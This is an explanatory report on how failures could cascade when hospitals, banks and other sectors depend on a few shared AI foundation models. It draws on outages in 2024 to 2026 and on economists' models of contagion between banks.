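# Modelling cascading failures when many sectors share a few AI foundation models

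## What does it mean for many sectors to depend on a few AI models?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as text, images and computer code, as a base for many products. Training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so most organisations that want to use AI rely on somebody else's model. The provider is the company that runs or releases the model. A user organisation is a hospital, bank, utility or other body whose work depends on the model. It may never deal with the provider, because it may buy software from a supplier that does. If enough user organisations depend on the same few models, a single fault can affect many of them at once, including organisations that have no business with each other.

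An organisation can use a model through its provider or run its own copy. With interface access, the organisation's software sends requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which return answers. The provider keeps the model and can change it or switch it off. Some providers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run a private copy, which the provider cannot take back. Developers can also train an existing model further for a particular task, such as reading radiology reports. The resulting model, called a fine-tune, may inherit the base model's flaws as well as its abilities.

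### From a patient's message to a base model

At Ochsner Health, a hospital group in New Orleans, an AI tool scans patients' messages to their doctors for worrying symptoms buried in long text. According to the American Medical Association article *Never terse, always on*, Ochsner worked with Epic, which makes its patient-record software, and the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 running on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The chain therefore runs from the hospital to its software supplier, the cloud service and the model provider, though the hospital may well deal only with Epic. Epic has many other customers, and Microsoft (2023) announced that the two companies were deploying dozens of AI assistants across Epic's products, built partly on OpenAI's models on Azure.

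Other hospitals use OpenAI's models more directly. Vanderbilt Health built its own assistant, which runs on an OpenAI model through Azure. It asks patients a few follow-up questions, then drafts a fuller message for them to send. With every question, the hospital's software gives the model a set of Vanderbilt's triage protocols and national nursing guidelines, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The trade magazine 24x7 describes a third case, an internal chatbot at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, which is mostly for nonclinical staff and also uses OpenAI models on Azure. These accounts show that three separate institutions share a model provider and a cloud, but they do not prove that all three use the same model today, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

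The harm from a failure depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully an organisation can replace the failed model with another model, older software or people. Vanderbilt's patients can always send their message as they first wrote it, so losing the assistant would do little harm. An agent that answers a telephone line would be harder to replace. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. If the agent stopped and calls went back to their old route, the nurses would face almost three times as many direct calls as they were used to.

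### The layers underneath

Sectors that share a foundation model also depend on the suppliers behind it. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divides the industry into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and user-facing applications. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the specialised chips. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together had nearly three-quarters of the cloud market. Training data came from more sources, though the advantage was shifting to large firms with their own data. Over 300 foundation models were available, but only a handful of firms made them, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta dominated in mid-2025.

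The figure of 300 models on the market is a poor guide to how many could fail independently. Gambacorta and Shreeti also describe agreements that, as of 2025, tied OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic to Amazon's. Under terms like these, a cloud failure also takes down the model, and a hospital's backup model may run in the same data centres as its main one. Ownership also crosses the layers of the supply chain. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports a later study from the same bank, which found large American technology firms operating in all five layers.

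However, concentration is not equally dangerous in every layer, because some layers can fail faster than others. A cloud service or a model can become unavailable within minutes. If Nvidia stopped shipping chips, those already in data centres would keep working, and the shortage would take effect over months.

### How a shared model can fail

An availability failure means the model cannot be reached. In a silent failure, the model still answers, but its answers have become wrong or unsafe and nobody has noticed yet.

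| Event | What happens | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The provider's service, or the cloud beneath it, stops working or runs out of capacity | Availability |
| Withdrawal | A government order, a court ruling or a business decision takes the model away | Availability |
| Bad update | The provider changes the model, and its answers get worse on some tasks | Usually silent |
| Shared error | The model has a blind spot from the start, and every user organisation gets it | Silent |
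| Compromise of the provider | An attacker enters the provider's systems and shuts the service down or tampers with the model | Either |

Outages are a familiar kind of failure, and several overlapped in September 2026. They disrupt work, but staff know within minutes that something is wrong and can switch to telephones or paper forms. The withdrawal of a model can last much longer and may be permanent, though it may come with notice.

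The harm from a silent failure grows until somebody notices the problem. Suppose an update makes a triage tool worse at recognising one kind of chest pain. The hospital sees fewer urgent flags, just as it would in a quiet week. Every other hospital using the same model sees a similar drop, so comparing figures with them wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Downloading the weights only partly changes this. A private copy keeps running through the provider's outages, and no update reaches it unless its owner installs one. But it has the same blind spots as every other copy, and when the provider finds a fault, nobody can repair all the copies at once. The same problem arose with ordinary software in November 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small utility inside millions, possibly billions, of devices. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) reports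 that organisations struggled to apply the repair because Log4j often lay hidden beneath layers of other software, and that experts expected the clean-up to take years. A fine-tuned copy of a model inside a supplier's product could be just as hard to find.

### Common shock, contagion and cascade

Common shock, contagion and cascade are easily confused terms for how trouble becomes widespread. A common shock is one event that hits many organisations directly and at the same time, as when a water main bursts and every house on the street loses its supply. None of the houses loses water because of a neighbour. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one organisation to another through a link between them, as when a cold passes from one office worker to the next. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each round causes the next. For example, a late train occupies a platform, so the train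 behind it has to wait and that train's crew misses its next departure. By evening, the delay has reached towns that the first train never served.

A single event can be more than one of these from different perspectives. Forscey and colleagues describe the Facebook outage of 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, somebody entered a faulty command, and a bug in the company's checking software let it run. The command disconnected the data centres. Facebook's address servers, which the rest of the internet uses to find the company, then automatically stopped announcing its location, and the network failure kept engineers out of the systems they needed to repair. The outage was a cascade inside the company but a common shock to the billions of people who lost the service for six hours and the small businesses that sold through it.

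Terms for these failures vary. Forscey and colleagues use "contagion" when identical copies of a component fail together or in quick succession, which this report mostly calls a common shock. Their "chain reaction", in which a failed supplier stops its customers, who then stop theirs, is what this report calls a cascade. The main concern with shared models is a hybrid they also describe, in which several critical organisations fail together and each failure starts its own chain reaction.

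Systemic risk is the possibility that one event sets off failures across many organisations, sectors or countries. What counts as systemic depends on which system is meant, and official bodies differ on this. The US cybersecurity agency CISA looks at 55 functions the nation cannot do without, such as water supply. The European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, looks for incidents in finance that threaten the wider economy. Forscey and colleagues note that the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast, might count as systemic under CISA's approach, though others would not call it that. When a model serves hospitals, banks and utilities, a definition confined to one sector will leave out part of the damage from a failure.

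### One firm at a time, or the whole system

Bank regulators make a similar distinction between microprudential rules, which aim to keep each firm safe, and macroprudential rules, which aim to keep the whole system safe. The need for macroprudential rules is easiest to see with a small calculation.

Suppose that 100 hospitals each use an AI tool that fails on one day in a hundred. If the tools fail independently, about one hospital loses its tool on an average day, and ten or more lose theirs together on roughly one day in 13 million. If all the tools instead rely on a single model that fails on one day in a hundred, the average is still one hospital a day, but all 100 hospitals lose their tools on the same day. An inspector who checks each hospital separately would find a 1% failure rate in either case, and could pass them all without learning whether their tools fail together.

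*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this contrast. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, study AI agents, which take actions such as moving money as well as giving answers. They argue that faults stay local and average out as the number of agents grows if each agent runs on its own model, but that part of the risk remains, however many agents there are, if they all run on one foundation model. They call this shared part "systematic", a term from investment theory for risk that spreading one's holdings cannot remove. The term is easily confused with "systemic", and they argue in part that a shared model turns systematic risk into systemic risk.

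A shared model might fail less often than the hundred separate tools it replaces, because it has more users to find its faults and more money to fix them. The calculation held the failure rate fixed, but a reliable enough shared model could lower the average harm while still making the worst day far worse.

### Where the worry came from

Security specialists made this argument about Microsoft Windows before foundation models existed. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cites an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. The report calls this dominance a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to a single blight. It gives the examples of Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that spread quickly because nearly every machine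 they reached had the same weaknesses.

Their most useful point is that redundancy, or keeping duplicates, protects well against random faults but not against attacks that exploit a shared flaw. If one generator breaks, another can start, but "having more computers with the same vulnerabilities cannot help" against such an attack. The defence has to come from using different kinds of machine. For the same reason, a second subscription to the same AI model won't protect a hospital from an attack that exploits a flaw in that model.

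The report appeared in a partisan setting, published by a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Geer (2003) soon defended its thesis in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, part of a published exchange over whether software monocultures existed and what they meant. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost a post as chief technology officer after the report came out, and in March 2006 Microsoft announced a feature to scramble code in Windows Vista, which would make machines look less alike to an attacker. Some diversity is therefore possible within one company's product. Researchers have since applied the idea of monoculture to automated decisions, calling it algorithmic monoculture.

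Gensler and Bailey (2020) argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that broad adoption of deep learning, the technique behind today's foundation models, could make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected while leaving gaps in regulation. Gensler later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The paper traced five routes to instability, which Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, summarises as data, model design, regulation, coordination between algorithms, and user interfaces. On data, firms that train on the same datasets will get "highly correlated predictions" and so tend to buy and sell together. On model design, Gensler and Bailey recalled how the financial sector relied on three credit-rating agencies to judge complex debt in the years before 2008. On user interfaces, similar chatbots could steer large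 numbers of customers towards the same investments.

These routes mostly involve firms making the same decisions and have little to do with provider outages. Gensler's later warning about a country relying on just a handful of foundation models, which Vereckey also reports, is closer to the present problem. *AI and Systemic Risk*, a column by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and two co-authors from the European Systemic Risk Board, covers both the single points of failure that come from having few providers and the similar bets that come from using similar models. It compares the features of AI with five standard sources of financial trouble: liquidity mismatch (long-term lending out of money that depositors can withdraw at once), common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutability, and leverage (investing with borrowed money). Liquidity mismatch and leverage are specific to finance, but the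 other three also apply to a hospital or a water company.

None of these works measures how large the risk is. Nagaraj and Lee come closest to a full mathematical account, but they say that their numbers are illustrative and that estimating the real ones from deployed systems remains unsolved. Economists already have tools for estimating how far distress would spread among banks and which institution's failure would do the most damage. The next question is whether those tools can measure the risk from shared AI models.

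## What have recent outages and withdrawals shown?

Nobody can switch off an AI provider to study the effects, so most evidence about shared failures comes from accidents. Four episodes between July 2024 and November 2026 cut many organisations off from software or AI models at once. Only two began with AI providers. All four were availability failures, so they provide almost no evidence about how a silent failure, in which a model keeps running but gives wrong outputs, would unfold.

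### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to millions of Windows machines at the same time, and a programming error crashed the machines that installed it. Someone had to repair each computer in person, which took hours at some organisations and days at others. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, large US banks and government systems had trouble, and some hospitals cancelled elective surgery.

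The best measurements come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used a system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks by monitoring networks from outside. Every three hours it probed the internet addresses of US hospitals that use Epic's patient-record software, and every two and a half hours it probed the interfaces through which that software exchanges records. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of its addresses that answered differed sharply from the hospital's two-week average, or if its record interface stopped responding. By this test, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) were disrupted immediately after CrowdStrike's update.

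Some of them, though probably not many, would have had trouble on any day. The record interfaces failed 128 times on 19 July, compared with an average of six times a day in the previous two weeks.

The researchers then checked by hand what 1,098 of the affected services did. They classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and portals for reading records. Another 15% supported operations such as staff scheduling. More than half were irrelevant to care, like donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the disruptions the address scans detected, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

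An external scan cannot show whether the nurses had a workaround or whether a patient was harmed. It also cannot show whether a service stopped because the hospital's own computers had crashed or because a supplier's had, which is the distinction needed to identify a cascade. The CrowdStrike outage was mainly a common shock, since each machine crashed because it had installed the same file. But several of the largest US laboratory companies also had delays or could not process results, so a hospital with no crashed computers might still have waited for blood tests. The study does not quantify these knock-on effects.

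A faulty AI model could be easier to fix than Falcon was, because a provider that serves its model over the internet can undo a bad update in one place, without anyone visiting hospitals to repair computers. But the fault could be harder to notice, because a model can fail without any visible sign, unlike a computer that crashes.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled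 both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Engineers could not fix the loss of access as they could an ordinary outage, and user organisations did not know when it would end. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the order, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

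Most users had a replacement within minutes. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), sessions in progress failed, but new requests went to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in all of Copilot, its coding assistant, and told customers that the other Claude models still worked. The strongest complaints came from cybersecurity and technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter from more than a hundred executives, at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asking the government to lift the ban and arguing that it took the best models away from defenders.

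The episode is weak evidence that organisations can cope with withdrawals in general. The two models had been out for three days, so few hospitals or banks could have built anything important on them, and the order spared the older models on which people did depend. The episode is more informative about how a withdrawal works. This one took effect within hours and on every cloud platform at once, so buying the model from Amazon instead of Microsoft gave no protection.

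Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and warned that it would block more harmless coding and debugging work than before. When the classifier blocked a request, Fable 5 notified the user and passed the request to Opus 4.8. Companies that had tested their software against the June version therefore had reason to test it again.

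Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quoted a note in which Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." The article also suggested that companies now had one more reason to keep their AI tools diversified.

### Three AI services down together

Less than three months later, on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down or faltering at once. The overlap tested how much it helped customers to spread their work over several providers. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' explanations. The times below come from the companies' status pages, as reported in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and by Info-Tech Research Group.

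| Service | Main incident (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 to shortly after 17:00 | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 16:55 | Routing error, with a fix at about 15:17 |

All three incidents were open from 14:43 to 16:16, or 93 minutes. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google logged no incident.

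Duke University offers its staff and students AI services from more than one provider. Duke IT's *AI – Confirmed Service Issue* (2026) reports that technicians confirmed at 11:11 local time that OpenAI's models were failing, which affected two campus services. Eighteen minutes later they added that Claude had problems too, and it did not recover until 12:34. For about an hour, users could not rely on Claude as the obvious alternative to OpenAI's models.

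Nobody appears to have confirmed a common cause. Many news reports blamed a failure in the eastern US region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's public incident history. A fault in Memphis is a more plausible explanation. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which means that other companies were also running work on its machines and that some of them were disrupted. If Anthropic or OpenAI was among them, one fault could explain more than one of the outages. The timing would fit for Claude, whose errors began within minutes of Grok's, but fits less well for ChatGPT, which failed more than an hour later.

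But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has linked its trouble to Memphis. An "infrastructure issue" could be almost anything, and a routing error can originate entirely within the company. OpenAI described an earlier incident in which a configuration change by its own engineers sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and took ChatGPT's website down for about 40 minutes.

### How surprising was the overlap?

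A short calculation makes the coincidence look damning. Suppose that three providers are each down 0.5% of the time, and that their failures are independent. The share of time when all three are down is

0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the three would be down together for about four seconds a year. At that rate, 93 minutes of joint downtime would take roughly 1,400 years to accumulate.

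A downtime of 0.5% is realistic. On 4 September, Notebookcheck found that OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days and Anthropic reported 99.4% for claude.ai. If those two services failed independently, they would be down together for about 11 minutes a year. Adding a third independent service that is down 0.5% of the time would cut this to between three and four seconds.

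The relevant uptime figures for user organisations are those for the programming interfaces, which their software calls. Uptime was 99.94% for OpenAI's and 99.5% for Anthropic's, which would put both down together for less than two minutes a year if their outages were independent. Uptime also varies over time. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) showed 98.82% for claude.ai, about twice the downtime of early September. It also depends on the service as well as the model. On 26 August, Anthropic (2026) showed 99.36% for claude.ai but 100% for its government service.

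Uptime percentages and the 93-minute figure define "down" differently. An uptime percentage can give a minor incident little or no weight, while the 93 minutes includes all the time when all three companies had an incident open, even the long stretch after OpenAI's fix. Incident time is far longer than downtime. IsDown (2026), whose data come from providers' official incident notices, counted 88.8 hours for Anthropic and 44.8 hours for OpenAI in January 2026, out of 744 hours in the month. At those rates, the two would overlap by chance for more than five hours a month. If a third provider had OpenAI's rate, all three would overlap for nearly four hours a year instead of four seconds. That rate is probably too high for Grok, which had no official incidents that January, but a 93-minute overlap no longer looks like a once-in-a-millennium event.

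The other weak assumption is that outages are independent. They can be correlated even if the providers share no equipment, because traffic peaks during the American working day, which is also when engineers tend to make changes. If all of the outages fell in the busiest quarter of the week, each provider would be down 2% of the time in those hours, and the time when all three are down at once would rise from four seconds a year to about a minute.

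When Claude and Grok failed, some of their customers presumably tried ChatGPT, and such a surge can overload a service that was working (a later section covers this mechanism). If that happened, the outages would be linked, but not by a common cause.

People noticed ChatGPT, Claude and Grok because those three failed together, but other trios might also have made the news. Ten well-known AI services form 120 possible trios. Chance alone produces about a minute of triple outage a year for any one trio, and so about two hours across all 120, even on the strict definition of downtime. Ten services is perhaps too many, since a trio of minor services would have attracted less attention. Five services form ten trios, which lowers the total to about ten minutes.

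The overlap is some evidence against complete independence, but only an engineering report can distinguish shared infrastructure from simultaneous peaks in demand. OpenAI (2026) published one after an outage on 23 July that affected ChatGPT and its programming interface for nearly seven hours. An infrastructure provider, which OpenAI did not name, had a maintenance system that extended a routine job to more network devices than intended, cutting traffic in and out of one region. After a partial recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic began dropping legitimate traffic, which caused a second wave of errors. A matching report from another AI company about the same devices would have proved a common shock. No such pair of reports exists for 3 September.

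### The outages of November 2026

The next cluster of outages was wider and mostly unrelated to AI providers. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describe what happened and what each organisation said about it.

| Date | Organisation | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
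| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other office services | Months-old software defect, heavy traffic and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | Flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions, which ran late | Internal software bug |
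| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures, which ran late | Unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or caused by an attack. Downdetector, which collects outage complaints, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. Yet Walker notes that there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. These occurred close together and affected well-known names.

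Microsoft's failure is the clearest cascade of the four episodes. Microsoft (2026) explained that the defect was in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. On 12 November three ordinary things happened together: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. When servers began to freeze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the gateways that were still working, which increased the load on those gateways. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that capacity was only 14% below normal at the start, but Microsoft lost more than 80% of the affected gateways. Email was out for almost 24 hours.

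The failure then spread to an AI provider. Anthropic sells a connector that lets Claude read a customer's Microsoft mail and calendar. The connector had errors from 16:03 UTC on 12 November to 16:40 the next day, which Anthropic (2026) attributed to Microsoft in its incident log. This documented failure spread from office software to an AI product, not the other way. Claude itself also had errors for about two and a half hours on 13 November, during Microsoft's outage. Anthropic did not link these errors to Microsoft in the log, but a list of simultaneous outages would have grouped them with the connector errors.

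AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. AI models had been finding security flaws in widely used software, including PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes, or patches, before attackers could exploit the flaws. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Hasty patches can break the systems they are meant to protect, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the banking outages.

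The evidence for this varies by organisation. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said publicly that NSA systems had failed to restart after PHP patches, which is compatible with the agency's own mention of maintenance. The claim about the banks first came from anonymous sources. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated two of the claims it checked unproven and a third misleading, because the official explanations differed. But six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI security patching for recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). JPMorgan Chase has said only that it had a software bug, which may or may not have come from a patch. Microsoft's defect came from a network fix that the company began installing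 in the summer. Microsoft did not immediately say what the fix was for, and it denied that AI or AI agents had caused the outage. The FAA did not mention patches in its explanation.

If the patching account is right even for just the NSA and a few banks, their outages could have a common origin and still be unlinked in the officials' sense. On that account, the NSA and Bank of America were both rushing to repair their systems under the same pressure, and some repairs went wrong in the same week, but no failure passed from one to the other. An organisation could be caught in that kind of common shock without using an AI model. Opinions differ on how long the pressure to patch will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the wave of discoveries and patches should peak and then subside as the underlying flaws disappear.

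JPMorgan's bug affected other banks, though the effects did not spread far. It delayed transactions involving those banks, so some of their customers waited for money even though their own bank's software was working. Economists have spent decades studying how problems spread through financial links between banks, such as these payments.

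## How do economists model the spread of failure between banks?

A bank's assets are what it owns, including the money that others owe it. Its liabilities are what it owes to depositors and other lenders. The difference is its equity, also called capital or net worth. Equity acts as a buffer because the bank's owners bear losses before its lenders do. Once losses exceed the equity, the bank is insolvent and cannot repay everyone in full. If some of its lenders are other banks, their assets shrink too, and they may also become insolvent.

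Economists model the spread of failure between banks in three main ways. Clearing models calculate how much every bank can pay when some cannot pay in full. Threshold models track the failures round by round. Forced-sale models cover banks that have never lent to each other but own the same assets, so one bank's hurried selling lowers the value of what the others hold. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) surveys all three.

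### Clearing: who can pay what

What a bank can pay depends on what it receives, which depends on what other banks can pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to solve for all these payments at once. In their model a bank pays either everything it owes or, if it has less than that, everything it has. Its owners get nothing until its lenders have had their money back, and lenders to a failed bank share what is left in proportion to what it owes them. The total payment of bank i is then

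pᵢ = min( dᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here dᵢ is everything bank i owes, eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the banking system, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. The sum is the money bank i actually receives from other banks. A clearing vector is a list of payments that satisfies the equation for every bank at once.

Suppose Bank A has 60 left after a run of bad loans and owes 100 to Bank B. Bank B has 20 of its own and owes 100 to Bank C. Bank C has 50 of its own and owes 60 to depositors.

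| Bank | Own assets | Receives | Owes | Pays | Equity if A had paid in full | Equity after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 100 | 60 | – | 0 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |

A pays the 60 it has. That gives B 80, all of which goes to C. C now has 130, pays its depositors their 60 and survives. A has paid 40 less than it owed, and this shortfall turns up again further down the chain: B's owners lose their 20 of equity, and C loses 20. B's buffer absorbed half of the loss and B passed on the other half. Clearing moves a loss around without making it any bigger. (Losses from an AI outage don't balance in this way, because no fixed sum passes from one organisation to the next.)

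A chain like this needs only one pass, starting with A. The equation is more useful for real banks, which lend to each other in loops. Glasserman and Young work through an example of four such banks, with 34 of equity between them. Households repay one of the banks only 40 of the 160 they owe it. At first that bank seems to have 140 for its lenders, including 100 due from another of the four. But its default brings down the other three in turn, and the last to fail is the bank that owed it the 100, which can now pay only 91.5. The first bank therefore has 131.5 at most, and the calculation has to be repeated until that figure settles at 130. All four banks fail. Their owners lose 34 and their depositors and other outside lenders lose 86, for a total of 120, the amount the households failed to repay.

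Eisenberg and Noe proved that a clearing vector always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. Their fictitious default algorithm finds it. The algorithm starts by assuming that every bank pays in full. It then identifies the banks that could not do so, recalculates all payments with those banks in default, and repeats these two steps until no new bank fails. Every round but the last adds at least one bank to the list of failures, and *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) notes that the algorithm takes at most n rounds for n banks.

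This calculation assumes that bankruptcy costs nothing. In practice, legal fees, delays and rushed sales use up part of a failed bank's assets, so each failure along the chain adds to the total loss. Glasserman and Young cite estimates by Bennett and Unal for the 25 largest banks in a set of US failures between 1986 and 2007, where legal and administrative costs ranged from 0.33% to 13.19% of assets, with a median of 5.69%. If a tenth of a failed bank's assets were lost this way, A would pay 54 instead of 60, B would have 74 and pay 66.6, and B and C would together lose 53.4 instead of 40.

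### Threshold cascades

Craig Furfine, an American economist, used a cruder method that is easier to apply to real data. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, includes it in a review of contagion models. Instead of calculating what a failed bank can pay, the modeller assumes that its lenders lose a fixed fraction, here called the loss rate. A bank then fails if

loss rate × (its loans to failed banks) > its equity

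The modeller makes one bank fail, checks all the others against this rule, adds any new failures to the list, and repeats the check until no more banks fail.

The assumed loss rate alone can change which banks fail. In the example above, with a loss rate of 40%, B loses 40 and fails, and C loses 40 and survives, which is the same result as clearing. With a loss rate of 100%, C loses all 100 it lent to B, which is more than its 90 of equity, so C fails too. A modeller who assumes total loss is describing the first days of a crisis, when nobody knows what a failed bank's debts will be worth, and will find more contagion than one who uses the losses in the final accounts.

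Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, used the threshold rule to ask how the pattern of lending affects the risk. They assumed total loss and let each bank spread its lending evenly over its borrowers. A bank that has lent an amount A to j other banks loses A/j when one of them fails. It is "vulnerable", meaning that a single failed borrower can bring it down, if

A/j > K

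where K is its equity. In their main simulation, loans to other banks make up 20% of each bank's assets and equity is 4%. A bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets when one of them fails, which is more than its equity. A bank with six borrowers loses 3.3% and survives.

Whether a first failure spreads through a large network depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure causes directly. In Gai and Kapadia's model it is

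R = (1/z) × Σ j k v(j) p(j,k)

where p(j,k) is the share of banks with j borrowers and k lenders, v(j) is the probability that a bank with j borrowers is vulnerable, and z is the average number of links per bank. If R is below one, each round of failures tends to be smaller than the last and the cascade dies out. If R is above one, a single failure can spread to a sizeable part of the whole system. Extra links push R in both directions. They give a failure more routes to travel along, which raises j and k, but they also spread each bank's lending more thinly, which lowers v(j). Contagion is therefore possible only in a middle range, where banks have enough links to pass on a failure but too few to dilute it.

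In this model, a bank that has already lost money on one borrower is more likely to fail if another defaults, but lending to more borrowers can make it safer. Most models of disease assume instead that a person's chance of catching a cold from one colleague doesn't depend on whether other colleagues have it, and that more contacts always mean more infection.

### Robust yet fragile

Gai and Kapadia then simulated 1,000 banks linked at random. For each average number of links per bank, they generated 1,000 networks, wiped out the outside assets of one random bank in each, and counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of the banks failed. Contagion broke out in about 80% of the networks when banks averaged three or four links. At each average above eight, it broke out in at most five of the 1,000 networks, but whenever it did, all 1,000 banks failed.

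They call this pattern "robust yet fragile", and the bank with six borrowers shows how it arises. If one borrower fails, the bank loses 3.3% of its assets and survives. If two fail, it loses 6.7% and fails too. In a dense network, nearly every bank can survive a single failure, so most shocks don't spread. But if a shock does bring down a few banks, the links that protected everybody now connect each surviving bank to several failed ones. A supervisor who watched such a system withstand shocks for years might reasonably conclude that it was safe. Gai and Kapadia warned against that inference in March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. The version the Bank of England published two years later, Gai and Kapadia (2010), applied the warning to the system's apparent resilience before 2007.

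Simpler networks give a similar result, and the reason is easier to see. Allen and Gale (2000) compared four banks in a ring, where each borrows from just one other, with a dense network of four banks that all lend to each other. The ring was more fragile because the whole loss from a failure fell on a single lender. Suppose ten banks have 10 of equity each and one of them loses 82. Its own equity absorbs 10, and the remaining 72 falls on its lenders. If all the banks lend to each other, the other nine lose 8 each and survive. In a ring, one lender takes the whole 72, fails and passes on 62, and eight of the ten banks fail before the loss runs out. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed that the dense network loses this advantage if the shock is big enough.

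Now let the first bank lose 118. In the dense network the other nine lose 12 each, and all of them fail. The tipping point comes when the shock exceeds

n × (equity of each bank)

which is the equity of the whole system, here 100. Above it, sharing the loss equally means that nobody survives. Two separate groups of five would do better: the group with the first bank would fail, depositors would bear the rest of the loss, and the other five banks would be untouched. All this assumes that the debts between banks are large enough to carry such losses, since a bank cannot default on more than it owes.

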